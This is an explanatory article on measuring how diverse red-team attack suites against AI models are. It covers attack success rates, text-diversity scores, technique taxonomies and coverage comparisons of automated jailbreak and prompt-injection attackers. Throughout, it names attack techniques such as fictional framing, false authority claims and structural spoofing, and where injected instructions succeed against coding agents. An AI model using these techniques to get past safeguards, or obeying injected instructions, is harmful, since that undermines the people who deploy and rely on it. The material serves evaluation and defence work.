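# Measuring the diversity of red-team attack suites and adversarial test agents

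## What it means for two attacks to be different

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before someone hostile does. In artificial intelligence, the system being attacked, called the *target*, is a model or a product built on one. A failure might be a model writing a page of dangerous instructions, or an agent (a model that acts through tools such as email and a browser) following a command that a stranger hid in a web page. A red team's attacks are diverse to the extent that they expose different failures rather than the same one repeatedly. Testers need to measure diversity because attacks can have a high success rate even if they all expose the same failure.

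Red teaming is now a common step before a release. Internal and external red teams tested the safeguards of Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced in autumn 2026, against cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse (Help Net Security, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, 2026). The *attacker* may be a person, a program or another model. Testers usually automate the search for weaknesses because searching by hand is slow and the models change quickly (Google DeepMind, 2025). *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each valid failure it caused in a population of defending models. An *attack suite* is a set of attacks or attackers that testers use together.

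### How often an attack succeeds

Jailbreaking means getting a model to comply with a request that its makers trained it to refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) splits a jailbreaking test into four parts: a base request, a transformation of that request (the attack itself), the target's response, and a human or automatic judge that decides whether the response counts as a success. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of successes, though the denominator varies from study to study.

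Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, define attack success as the share of attempts that work. Wallace and colleagues instead count broken test scenarios, meaning those in which at least one attack works. The two measures can give very different results. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per try. If the tries are independent, repeating the same attack gives about a 60% chance of at least one success after 90 tries and 98% after 400.

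Chouldechova and colleagues found this gap in a published comparison on the same Llama 2 model, where one method scored 89% with 392 responses per request and its rival scored 31% with only one. They also sent 160 requests to a smaller Llama 2 model with no attack applied, sampling 50 responses to each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success, though they note that some of the requests were hardly harmful. Repeated sampling can therefore raise a scenario-level ASR substantially without a new attack, or even with no attack at all.

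ASR also depends on the choice of judge. Wan and colleagues ran eight automatic judges on the same responses from two models and got ASRs ranging from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator's labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Even so, 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers Wan and colleagues reviewed reported an ASR, while only 11 evaluated the diversity of the attacks.

### Wording, technique and what breaks

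Two attacks can differ in their wording, their technique, or what they break. A *technique* is the general method by which an attack works, whatever its wording or goal. For example, framing a request as fiction is one technique, and falsely claiming authority is another. Attacks that break different things may break different targets or exploit different *failure modes* of the same target. A failure mode is a way the target can go wrong, and two failure modes are distinct if fixing one might not fix the other.

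Attacks that differ only in wording are easy to produce. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, study prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads. They calculate that 50 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow about 10^250 possible texts, but they expect the ones that work to follow a comparatively small number of recurring strategies. They therefore classify attacks only by how the injected text is constructed, and not by goal, delivery route or search method, because an attacker can change the topic, channel and much of the wording while keeping the same construction. The number of distinct texts in a suite therefore doesn't show how many techniques it contains.

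A paraphrase, then, changes an attack's wording but not its technique. *GitInject* (2026) tested whether rewording changes which attacks succeed against an AI agent that works on software repositories. A model wrote ten paraphrases of each of two attacks, keeping the goal but varying the phrasing, the order of the sections and the innocent text around them. All twenty paraphrases succeeded when placed in the agent's configuration file, and all twenty failed when placed in the description of a proposed code change. The original texts had produced the same results, so the paraphrases revealed no new weaknesses, and placement determined the outcome. The test was small, with one target model and a single run per variant.

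There is also some evidence that paraphrasing a request matters. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares translated requests in 44 languages with two paraphrases of each. The paraphrases broke every model slightly more often, by 0.06 percentage points on Qwen3.5-27B and by 1.89 points on Olmo-3.1-32B, where the rate rose from 9.3% to 11.2%. The study concludes that paraphrases reach failures which the original wording misses. On Olmo, across all combinations of language and request, the paraphrases did better in 4,554 and the original wording in 2,603, with the rest tied. That count probably exaggerates the effect, because each request had two paraphrases and only one original wording, and when successes are rare, the side with twice as many tries will more often have at least one. The difference in average rates does not have this problem, and it held in 43 of the 44 languages for Olmo.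 Rewording seems to raise the success rate by a point or two on some models, which is a reason to include a few paraphrases in a suite but a weak reason to count each one as a new attack.

Attacks that use different techniques can also have text that a computer measures as similar. Such comparisons usually rely on an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Closeness is commonly measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured it for attacks that shared a harmful request, a technique, or both. With one embedding model and one list of techniques, pairs that shared both had a mean similarity of 0.717. Changing only the technique lowered it to 0.649, while changing only the request lowered it to 0.347. Across two embedding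 models and two lists of techniques, changing the request affected similarity two to five times as much as changing the technique. Two attacks on different topics can therefore have low similarity even when they use the same technique.

What an attack breaks depends not only on its text but also on the target model and where the text is placed. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defending models, then replayed the attacks it found for each model against the other eight, and the attacks did not always work. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) kept the content of an attack the same but moved it between the data an agent reads and the schema that describes its tools. In a pilot with 40 runs per model and location, the weaker location differed between models, although the study treats this result as only qualitative because the sample is so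 small. Song and colleagues found that the techniques behind successful attacks also varied by model. Attacks that succeeded on GPT-5-mini relied most on fictional framing, while those that succeeded on Claude Opus 4.6 relied most on requests broken into steps. An attacker that knew only one of these techniques would assess one model fairly but make the other look safer than it is.

### Why a narrow suite misleads

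An attacker needs only one technique that works, so a target is as robust as its weakest point. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, put the consequence for testing as an inequality. Group the techniques into classes, and let R_c be the survival rate for class c: the share of scenarios in which the target holds out against a best-effort attacker who may use only that class. Let K be the set of all classes and S the set that the testers try. Then

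$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c \in K} R_c$$

This follows because every class in S is also in K, and adding entries to a list can lower its minimum but never raise it. Suppose a target survives 90%, 75% and 30% of attacks from three classes of technique. A suite that covers only the first two gives a worst case of 75%, and more attempts with those two classes will not reveal the 30%. The error always overstates the target's robustness. It is zero only if the suite includes a class with the lowest survival rate, and the suite's own results cannot show whether it does.

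The gap can be large in practice. Damianakis and Psounis quote Google DeepMind's figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts. On the same scenarios, it withstood the attacker in only 36% when the attacker was limited to one technique, a form of structural spoofing, in which the planted text imitates the format of a more trusted source. The unrestricted attacker succeeded less often even though it could have used the same technique, which suggests that its search used its attempts on other techniques.

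Even the true minimum survival rate over single classes can overstate robustness. If one class breaks half of the scenarios and another breaks the other half, each leaves a survival rate of 50%, but an attacker who can use both breaks every scenario. The overlap between two attackers' successes therefore matters as well as the number of successes each has.

Searching for a higher ASR can make a suite narrower. ASPIRE, an automated red-teaming system whose results the *AUTOPI* paper cites, counts each distinct combination of consequence, method and environment as one vulnerability. A version of its search that only refined attacks that had already worked reached an ASR of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. Another version, which only looked for new openings, had a lower ASR of 40.0% but found 81. Ranking the two by ASR would therefore favor the version that found fewer than a third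 as many vulnerabilities to repair.

In the same system's tests of defences, MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities, PI-Guard 12.5% and Spotlighting 7.3%, yet PI-Guard lowered the ASR the most. A developer who chose by ASR would have picked PI-Guard and kept some vulnerabilities that MELON removes. ASR is still the right measure of how often a given stream of attacks will succeed, but it is a bad guide to how many distinct vulnerabilities remain. Some researchers therefore now also report technique coverage, the share of a fixed list of techniques that succeed at least once.

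### Four attackers and two targets

In a hypothetical example, attacker A and a reworded version of it, A′, each break target 1 in 80% of tries and never break target 2. Attacker B breaks target 2 in 40% of tries and never breaks target 1, and attacker C breaks each target in 10% of tries. The average success rate weights the two targets equally.

| Attacker | ASR against target 1 (share of tries) | ASR against target 2 (share of tries) | Average ASR |
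|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| A′ (A reworded) | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| B | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A tester who can run only two attackers and picks them by average ASR will choose A and A′, which never break target 2, however many tries they get. If the developer then fixes the weakness that A exploits, the pair's ASR falls from 40% to zero. That result looks excellent, but B still breaks target 2 in 40% of tries.

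The two middle columns form a *payoff matrix*, a table that gives the result of every attacker against every target. Each attacker's row is its *response profile*. A and A′ have the same profile, which a tester can see from the numbers without reading either attack.

Some measures of diversity treat the matrix as a game in which the attacker picks a row and the defender picks a column. The game is *zero-sum* if one side's gain always equals the other's loss. Real training is often not zero-sum. In Wallace and colleagues' set-up, for example, the rewards are typically asymmetric because the defender must also finish its original task.

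In a *transitive* game, one strength score per agent determines every result, and the agent with the higher score always does better, so rock-paper-scissors cycles cannot occur. The example is not transitive because A does better than B against target 1 but worse against target 2, so no single ranking of the attackers can be right for both targets.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for each side, where neither side can gain by changing only its own. A strategy may be a random mixture, such as playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. In the example, the attacker's equilibrium strategy mixes B with A or A's copy and leaves out C.

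The number of different attackers depends on how they are counted. There are four texts, but only three attackers if A′ is excluded as a paraphrase, or if only distinct response profiles are counted. One could also argue for two, because a tester who splits the tries evenly between A and B breaks target 1 in 40% of them and target 2 in 20%, which beats C on both. But C may break target 1 with a different technique, through a failure mode that the repair for A does not fix. C would then be the only attacker that can still break target 1 after the repair, despite having the lowest average ASR, and success rates alone cannot rule this out.

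## Distances between attack texts

The easiest way to estimate a suite's diversity is to compare the texts of its attacks, because this requires no list of techniques and no access to the target. The simplest measures are based on repeated words, and the others use embeddings.

### Repeated words

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words. *Distinct-n* is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-grams. "The cat sat down" and "the cat ran off" together contain eight words, six of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.75. They contain six 2-grams, five of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.83.

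*Self-BLEU* is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how far a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each text against all the others and averages the results, so a lower value means more diversity (*Evaluation of Text Generation*, 2020). If only single words are counted, each cat sentence shares two of its four words with the other, and Self-BLEU is 0.5. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) still uses 1 minus the single-word version as its main diversity score, to match earlier red-teaming papers. The single-word version ignores word order, and every version treats a synonym as a new word, so a paraphrase can score as a different attack.

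### Average distance and thresholds

Embeddings should handle synonyms better. The usual measure is the mean pairwise cosine distance, where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. For n texts with embeddings e₁ to eₙ,

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

*OpenRT* (2026), a red-teaming framework, computes this measure over successful prompts only and takes a high value to mean a broader range of strategies. But one technique applied to many topics can also produce a high value, because embeddings reflect topic more than technique.

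An average also hides how the texts are arranged. Suppose a suite has ten attacks in two unrelated groups, each consisting of five identical texts. Of the 45 pairs, 25 have a distance of 1 and the rest have a distance of 0, so the mean is 5/9, or about 0.56. A suite of ten different attacks with a distance of 5/9 between every pair has the same mean but no repeats.

Friedman and Dieng (2022) also object, in *The Vendi Score*, that average distance becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. Suppose a large suite has m equally common kinds of text, with distance 0 between texts of the same kind and 1 between texts of different kinds. The average distance is then 1 − 1/m, which rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when the number of kinds goes from two to four, but only from 0.98 to 0.99 when it goes from 50 to 100.

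Testers can instead count the attacks that are far enough apart. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *JPRO*, count an attack as unique if its embedding similarity is below 0.6, and record how many tries an attacker needs to find five unique attacks for one request. Their system needed 11.73 tries on average. This result is easy to understand, but it depends on the cut-off. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, flags pairs as near-duplicates only above 0.95, so a pair with a similarity of 0.8 would count as a repeat under the *JPRO* rule but not under Tava's.

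The 0.6 cut-off may be too strict for finding new techniques. Song and colleagues measured a mean similarity of 0.649 between attacks that shared a request but used different techniques, so a typical pair of this kind would count as one attack. The two studies used different embedding models, though, so their similarity scores may not be comparable.

### The Vendi score

The *Vendi score* converts similarities into an effective number of unrelated texts. It takes four steps:

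1. Write the similarity of every pair into an n-by-n matrix K, with 1s on the diagonal.
2. Divide the matrix by n.
3. Find its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its independent directions. Here they are never negative and always add up to 1, so they behave like shares.
4. Compute the entropy of these shares, which is larger when they are more equal, and take its exponential:

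$$VS = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Bigr)$$

For two unrelated texts, the eigenvalues are 1/2 and 1/2, the entropy is ln 2, and the score is exactly 2. Now add a copy of the first text:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of K/3 are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The entropy is (2/3) ln(3/2) + (1/3) ln 3 ≈ 0.637, and the score is e^0.637 ≈ 1.89. The copy lowers the score slightly because the two kinds of text are no longer equally common. The mean pairwise distance falls much further, from 1 to 0.67.

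The Vendi score also distinguishes the two suites of ten, even though their mean distances are equal. The suite with two groups of identical texts scores 2, and the suite with ten evenly spaced texts scores 6.

The Vendi Score's weakness for red teaming is that it gives rare attacks little weight. A suite with 100 copies of one attack and a single unrelated attack scores 1.06, although the unrelated attack may be the more important discovery. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalizes the score to a family with an adjustable order q, (Σλᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)), which approaches the original score as q approaches 1. Low orders give rare items more weight, so the same suite scores 1.72 at order 0.1. The infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates. No score in the family can exceed the number of texts, so testers should compare suites of equal size.

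### Prompts or responses

All of these measures can be applied to the attacker's prompts, to show how varied the inputs are, or to the target's unsafe responses, to show how varied the harmful output is. Many prompts can lead to much the same harmful answer, and one prompt can produce several different ones if sent repeatedly. A tester who measures responses should first discard the safe ones, because a mixture of refusals and harmful answers will look diverse even if the harmful answers are all alike.

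Varied responses don't imply varied prompts. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) found that an attacker rewarded for diverse responses produced less diverse prompts than one rewarded for new prompts. They suggest that prompts which draw out diverse responses may be ones the attacker has already tried many times.

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, studied model responses by keeping each harmful request fixed and varying only the sampling. Their method starts 1,024 short partial responses and keeps a subset to which the model assigns high probability and whose embeddings are far apart. It then extends the kept responses and selects again, until 16 or 64 full responses remain. They compared this method with independent sampling and with diverse beam search, an older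 method that penalizes repeated words across parallel responses.

The tests covered four open-weight models and 100 requests from each of four benchmarks. ASR here is the share of requests with at least one unsafe response. With 64 responses per request, ASR averaged 96% for the new method, 70% for independent sampling and 61% for diverse beam search. With 16 responses, the averages were 83%, 45% and 43%.

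The study then measured the diversity of the unsafe responses in nine ways: distinct-1 and distinct-2, four versions of Self-BLEU, the entropy of single words, cosine distance, and a diversity score based on BERTScore, which compares texts through word embeddings. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the new method came first on all nine for all four benchmarks. The results for one benchmark, AdvBench, show the pattern:

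| Sampling method (64 responses) | ASR (share of requests) | Distinct-2 (higher is more diverse) | Self-BLEU, four-word sequences (lower is more diverse) | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 75% | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Diverse beam search | 88% | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Hajra and colleagues' method | 97% | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

On the other models, the method beat diverse beam search by a wide margin on every measure and beat independent sampling on most of them. Its lead in cosine distance is unsurprising because it selects responses for embedding distance, so its lead in word-based measures, which it does not optimize directly, is better evidence of diversity. However, each average covers only the requests for which that method found at least two unsafe responses, so the three methods' averages come from different sets of requests.

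In this comparison, the methods also produce equal numbers of full responses but use unequal computing time. Generating 64 diverse responses took 8% to 29% of the time needed for 1,024 independent ones, while 64 independent responses should take about 6%. The method still saved a lot of computation compared with generating all 1,024 responses, because its ASR was at least 97% of theirs on every model and benchmark.

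Hajra and colleagues also compared diverse sampling with five methods that search for better prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with AdvBench, these methods reached ASRs of 15% to 48%, against 71% for diverse sampling with 16 responses. But the prompt-search methods had only one response to each prompt, and when the researchers drew more responses for three of them, their ASRs rose too. The result is therefore weak evidence against searching for prompts. The researchers recommend combining prompt search with sampling, because some failures are too rare to find by sampling alone. On a larger model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, 1,024 responses per request produced an ASR of only 56%.

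The study also used the unsafe responses as negative examples in safety training. The ASR fell from 75% to 36% with examples from independent sampling, to 41% with those from diverse beam search, and to 24% with those from the new method. Hajra and colleagues attribute the larger drop to wider coverage of failure modes. The number of examples may also have contributed, because the new method found unsafe responses to more requests, and usually more of them per request than independent sampling did. Different unsafe texts also do not necessarily reflect different failure modes. Two harmful answers to the same request may both result from a single failure to refuse, and one repair could remove both.

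### Distances as training rewards

Reinforcement learning tends to make an attacker's prompts less diverse, because it reinforces the first few attacks that work. In 2024, several groups tried to prevent this by adding text distances to the reward. Hong and colleagues rewarded their "curiosity-driven" attacker for eliciting harmful responses and added two novelty rewards, one for low Self-BLEU against all its earlier prompts and one for low cosine similarity to them. They also added a bonus to encourage randomness.

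The resulting prompts were more diverse than those of an attacker rewarded only for success, and they drew toxic responses at a similar or higher rate. Randomness alone raised embedding diversity slightly and left Self-BLEU unchanged. Adding the Self-BLEU reward improved both measures. However, this evidence is somewhat circular because the study evaluated diversity with the same two kinds of measure it had used as rewards.

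Searching for novel attacks can also lead an attacker to responses that the judge misclassifies. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic responses from a safety-trained Llama 2 model. In one of their published examples, the classifier used as the judge gave an 85% probability of toxicity to a response that only told the user the question made no sense. If the judge makes many different errors, an attacker that exploits them will look both successful and diverse.

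*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) points out a problem with averaging similarity over the whole history of attacks. Suppose an unusual attack has a mean similarity of 0.20 to 1,000 earlier ones. After the attacker uses it once, an exact copy has a mean similarity to the history of (200 + 1)/1,001, or 0.201. The novelty reward barely changes, so the attacker can keep repeating the same outlier. DiveR-CT instead averages over only the nearest neighbors, 16 in the main experiments. After 16 copies, all the nearest neighbors are identical to the attack and the novelty reward is at its minimum. DiveR-CT also requires attacks to pass a harmfulness threshold instead of rewarding ever more harmful responses, which leaves the attacker more freedom to vary its attacks.

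At nearly equal ASRs of about 87%, DiveR-CT scored higher than the curiosity method on every diversity measure. Its mean cosine distance was only slightly higher (0.378 versus 0.360), while the gap was larger on a rescaled Vendi score based on embeddings (0.110 versus 0.076). In a separate test at an ASR of about 69%, Zhao and colleagues went back to comparing each attack with the full history. This increased the mean distance from 0.391 to 0.411 but worsened the Vendi scores and the Self-BLEU measure. So an attacker can raise the average distance while becoming less diverse by other measures.

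Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI's approach. A language model first writes many different goals, and the attacker then makes a series of attempts at each one. The diversity reward for a new attempt is 1 minus its similarity to the closest earlier attempt in the series. One version of the reward removes the goal from the embeddings before comparing them. The jailbreaking tests against GPT-4 Turbo gave these averages, with diversity based on cosine similarity:

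| Attacker | Overall diversity | Diversity with goal removed | ASR (share of attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity rewards | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Multi-step, ordinary diversity reward | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Multi-step, goal removed from reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The untrained attacker had the highest diversity and almost never succeeded, which is a good reason to report distances only for attacks that work. The curiosity attacker had four times the diversity score of the one trained only for success, yet Beutel and colleagues judged its attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye". Their judgment was informal, and *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) notes that people tend to confuse the diversity of texts with their quality. But if the judgment is right,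 a fourfold increase in embedding distance came with little variety that a person would recognize.

Later work still rewards attackers for diversity but criticizes how it is measured. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) still penalizes both Self-BLEU and cosine similarity, though it compares each new attack only with past successful attacks. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, argue that diversity in words or embeddings need not produce different attack styles or categories of harm. They therefore reward an attacker for producing attacks in a specified style and category.

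### Why the scores go wrong

An attacker can raise its diversity score with edits that make no difference to the attack. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could easily do this by adding arbitrary text, and they introduced a penalty for length. The penalty discourages long padding, but short edits can still raise the score.

Length also distorts scores even when nobody is trying to raise them. Longer texts repeat more words, so their distinct-n ratios fall. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* shows this with 500 news articles averaging 452 words. Their distinct-n ratios for n from 1 to 4 summed to 2.64 out of a possible 4. Keeping only the first three sentences of each article, about 76 words on average, raised the sum to 3.04. Self-BLEU correlated only weakly with length. A suite of short attacks can therefore score higher on distinct-n than a suite of long ones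 without using more techniques.

The choice of *encoder*, the model that produces the embeddings, can affect measured diversity as much as the texts do. If one encoder gives two attacks a similarity of 0, their Vendi score is 2. If another gives them 0.8, the score is 1.38. Some encoders may also miss differences that simpler measures detect. In the same comparison of news texts, the average BERTScore similarity stayed between 0.67 and 0.70 for both human and machine writing and did not separate the two. A measure of repeated grammatical patterns separated them clearly. The Vendi score cannot correct for an encoder's omissions because its only input is the similarity matrix.

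### Removing topic and length

One remedy for the effect of topic is to remove the goal from each embedding. Beutel and colleagues take the embeddings of all the goals in a training batch and find the directions that they span. They then subtract the part of each attack's embedding that lies along those directions:

$$\phi_{\text{style}}(x)=\phi(x)-\phi(x)P$$

Here φ(x) is the embedding of attack x, and P is the matrix that projects onto the goal directions. Similarity between the remainders, φ(x) − Pφ(x), should depend more on style or technique.

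The subtraction separates style from topic imperfectly. The goals are example attacks, so their embeddings contain some style, and subtracting them removes that style along with the topic. The result also depends on which goals are in the batch. The jailbreaking attackers often ignored their assigned goals, and the multi-step ones succeeded in only 3% of attempts when a judge checked for the specific goal. If an attacker drifts to other topics, subtracting the assigned goals may leave those topics in the remainder.

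An earlier version of *PersonaTeaming* (2025) measures how each successful attack differs from its seed prompt, then compares those differences across attacks. This reduces the influence of the original topic, but it requires a known seed and still counts changes in wording as well as changes in technique.

The simplest way to control for length is to cut every text to the length of the shortest. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* calls this impractical for published comparisons, since a shorter new text would require recomputing all the old scores, and the old texts may be unavailable. Cutting an attack can also remove the part that makes it work. Tava keeps the texts whole and compares only pairs of similar average length, in three bands divided at 184 and 244 characters. A band counts only if both attackers have at least 15 pairs in it, so an attacker whose attacks become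 much longer may leave some bands with too few pairs to use. This control also doesn't detect attacks padded with different text of the same length.

The most direct way to control for topic is to compare only attacks with the same goal. Tava draws eight attacks for each of 26 goals and averages the cosine distances between valid attacks within each goal. It uses this average as the basis for measuring how much diversity an attacker retains through training. Differences between goals then cannot raise the score. However, an attacker that succeeds on one goal can score as well as one that succeeds on all 26, so testers need to report separately how many goals the attacker succeeded on. Distances within a goal may also be a weak measure of variety in technique. In Song and colleagues' data, changing only the technique lowered similarity only slightly, and a set of loose paraphrases might lower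 it as much.

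## Counting techniques and kinds of failure

Text distances respond more to topic than to technique, so a tester who wants to know how many techniques an attacker has can count them directly. This requires a taxonomy (a fixed list of categories) and a person or model to sort the attacks into it. Rewording an attack doesn't raise the count unless it changes the category.

### Coverage

To compute coverage, testers choose a taxonomy, label each successful attack with its categories, and find the share of categories with at least one success.

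The categories counted can be techniques or kinds of failure. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses six kinds of failure, including data exfiltration and inappropriate use of tools. A category counts as covered once a detector's score for it passes a threshold. The search has to keep coverage above a set level, so it can't focus on only one category. It found 47 vulnerabilities in the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, with at least one in every category.

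Coverage depends on the target as well as the attacker. If a technique never succeeds, the attacker may not have tried it, or the target may have resisted it. Testers should therefore also report which techniques the attacker tried.

The same labels can show what a fixed benchmark tests, whether or not its attacks work. Damianakis and Psounis applied PIAtlas, their taxonomy of prompt injections, to public collections of attacks. Four benchmarks that researchers often use to evaluate agent defences each contained only two to four of the taxonomy's six classes. They also labelled 4,000 attack templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant with defences in place. Obfuscation appeared in 69% of these but in only 5% of the benchmark templates. Most competition entries failed, so the 69% shows what people tried rather than what worked. Even so,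 a defence can do well on these benchmarks without being tested against much of what a determined attacker would try.

### Evenness and overlap

Coverage treats a technique with one success the same as a technique with a hundred. Measures of evenness show how the successes spread over the categories. If there are K categories and p_k is the share of successes in category k, the normalized Shannon entropy H and the Simpson index D are

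$$H=\frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k}{\ln K},\qquad D=1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k^2$$

H runs from 0, when every success falls in one category, to 1, when all categories have equal shares. D is the probability that two successes drawn at random (with replacement) come from different categories, and its maximum is 1 − 1/K. Suppose three suites each have 12 successes, and the taxonomy has four techniques:

| Suite | Successes per technique | Coverage | Normalized entropy | Simpson index |
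|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Y | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Z | 6, 6, 0, 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

X and Y have the same coverage, but both indices show that X relies mostly on one technique. Entropy ranks X above Z because it gives more weight to rare categories, while the Simpson index ranks Z above X because it depends mainly on the most common ones. K also has to include the categories without a success. If K included only the two techniques that Z used, Z's entropy would rise to 1, the same as Y's.

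These indices work best when each attack has one label. Many attacks combine techniques, and the *Jaccard distance* can compare their sets of labels. For two attacks with technique sets A and B,

$$d_J(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose one successful attack combines fiction with an authority claim, a second combines an authority claim with urgency, and a third uses only encoding. The first two share one of the three techniques they use between them, so their distance is 2/3. The third shares no techniques with either, so its distance to each is 1. The mean distance over the three pairs is 0.89.

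This mean tends to be higher when each attack has fewer technique labels. If two attacks each use one technique drawn at random from a list of ten, their expected distance is 0.90. If each uses five, also drawn at random, it is 0.65.

### AUTOPI

In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis used coverage to compare four automated attackers. Their own attacker, also called AUTOPI, works through a version of PIAtlas with 6 classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. In each scenario, it first tries one fixed attack from the benchmark. A language model then writes a short injection for each sub-technique and rewrites each failed one up to three times, using a judge's diagnosis of the failure. AUTOPI stops at the first success or after 529 attempts.

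The other three attackers aim for a high ASR. PIMiner builds a library of strategies before the attack, CtH ("Climbing the Hill") trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning, and AutoDojo uses a language model to improve its injections in a loop. The main comparison uses AgentDojo, a benchmark of 949 scenarios, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. The target is the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B.

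To measure coverage, Damianakis and Psounis took the first success in each broken scenario and had Claude Opus 5.5 label the techniques in the text in three separate calls. The calls included neither the attacker's name nor the sub-technique AUTOPI had intended. The researchers counted a technique if it was labeled in at least two of the three calls.

| Attacker | ASR (share of scenarios, equal computing cost) | Techniques with a success (of 34) | Mean techniques in 98 successes | Mean Jaccard distance |
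|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI, full sweep of the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 | 0.75 |
| AUTOPI, rewriting the fixed attack only | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 | – |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 | 0.60 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 | 0.33 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% (without the hardest of four suites) | 21 | 18.9 | 0.45 |

The full sweep broke about half as many scenarios as CtH, but its successes covered ten more techniques. More than 99% of CtH's successes included a claim of authority, whereas no technique appeared in more than 72% of the sweep's successes. The two versions of AUTOPI show the same trade-off between ASR and coverage, although they use the same models. With 529 attempts each, the version that rewrites the fixed attack broke 67.0% of scenarios and the sweep broke 42.9%.

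A shorter version of AUTOPI that never rewrites its failed attacks covered 26 techniques with 230 successes, while none of the other three attackers covered more than 22, with up to 788 successes. Coverage tends to grow with the number of successes, which should have favored PIMiner and CtH.

Damianakis and Psounis also compared equal samples, averaging the number of techniques over many random sets of 98 successes per attacker. The sweep still led, but by much less, with 22.9 techniques against 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for CtH. This is partly because about a quarter of the sweep's successes come from the fixed attack, which is a single text. In samples of 132 successes from scenarios that the fixed attack does not break, the sweep led PIMiner by 26.0 techniques to 20.8.

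The order reverses in very small samples, where PIMiner covers more techniques than the sweep. On AgentDojo, samples of eight successes covered 14.3 techniques for PIMiner and 10.1 for the sweep, which leads only from 60 successes on. On a second benchmark, IPI Arena, which has only 41 scenarios, samples of eight covered 16.9 techniques for PIMiner, 13.5 for CtH and 8.8 for the sweep.

The reversal occurs because some attackers combine more techniques in each attack. On IPI Arena, PIMiner's injections averaged 5.2 technique labels each, while the sweep's averaged 1.6. Eight injections with 1.6 labels each can cover at most about 13 techniques, so the sweep could not have matched PIMiner at that sample size.

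Coverage counts every technique in a successful attack, including any that contributed nothing to the success. The benchmark's fixed attack is a single text but covers five techniques. A short injection that succeeds with a single technique is better evidence that the technique works. For longer injections, a tester could remove the techniques one at a time and see which removals make the attack fail.

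Too few attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust target, to rank the attackers. The sweep broke 6 of 97 scenarios and covered nine techniques, while CtH broke five and covered seven. The fixed attack accounts for four of the sweep's six successes and five of its nine techniques, so the sweep's lead depends on the other two successes.

### ASPIRE

AUTOPI's categories describe only how an attacker constructs the text. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes attacks by what they achieve and where they enter. For example, a disguised request that causes an unwanted email would count as one vulnerability if it came from a calendar entry and as another if it came from a web page.

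Two parts of the system propose tests. The Explore part looks for consequences and routes that no test has yet confirmed, while the Exploit part repeats and extends attacks that have fully or partly worked. A run has eight rounds, and each part proposes up to eight tests per round. ASR here is the share of tests that succeed.

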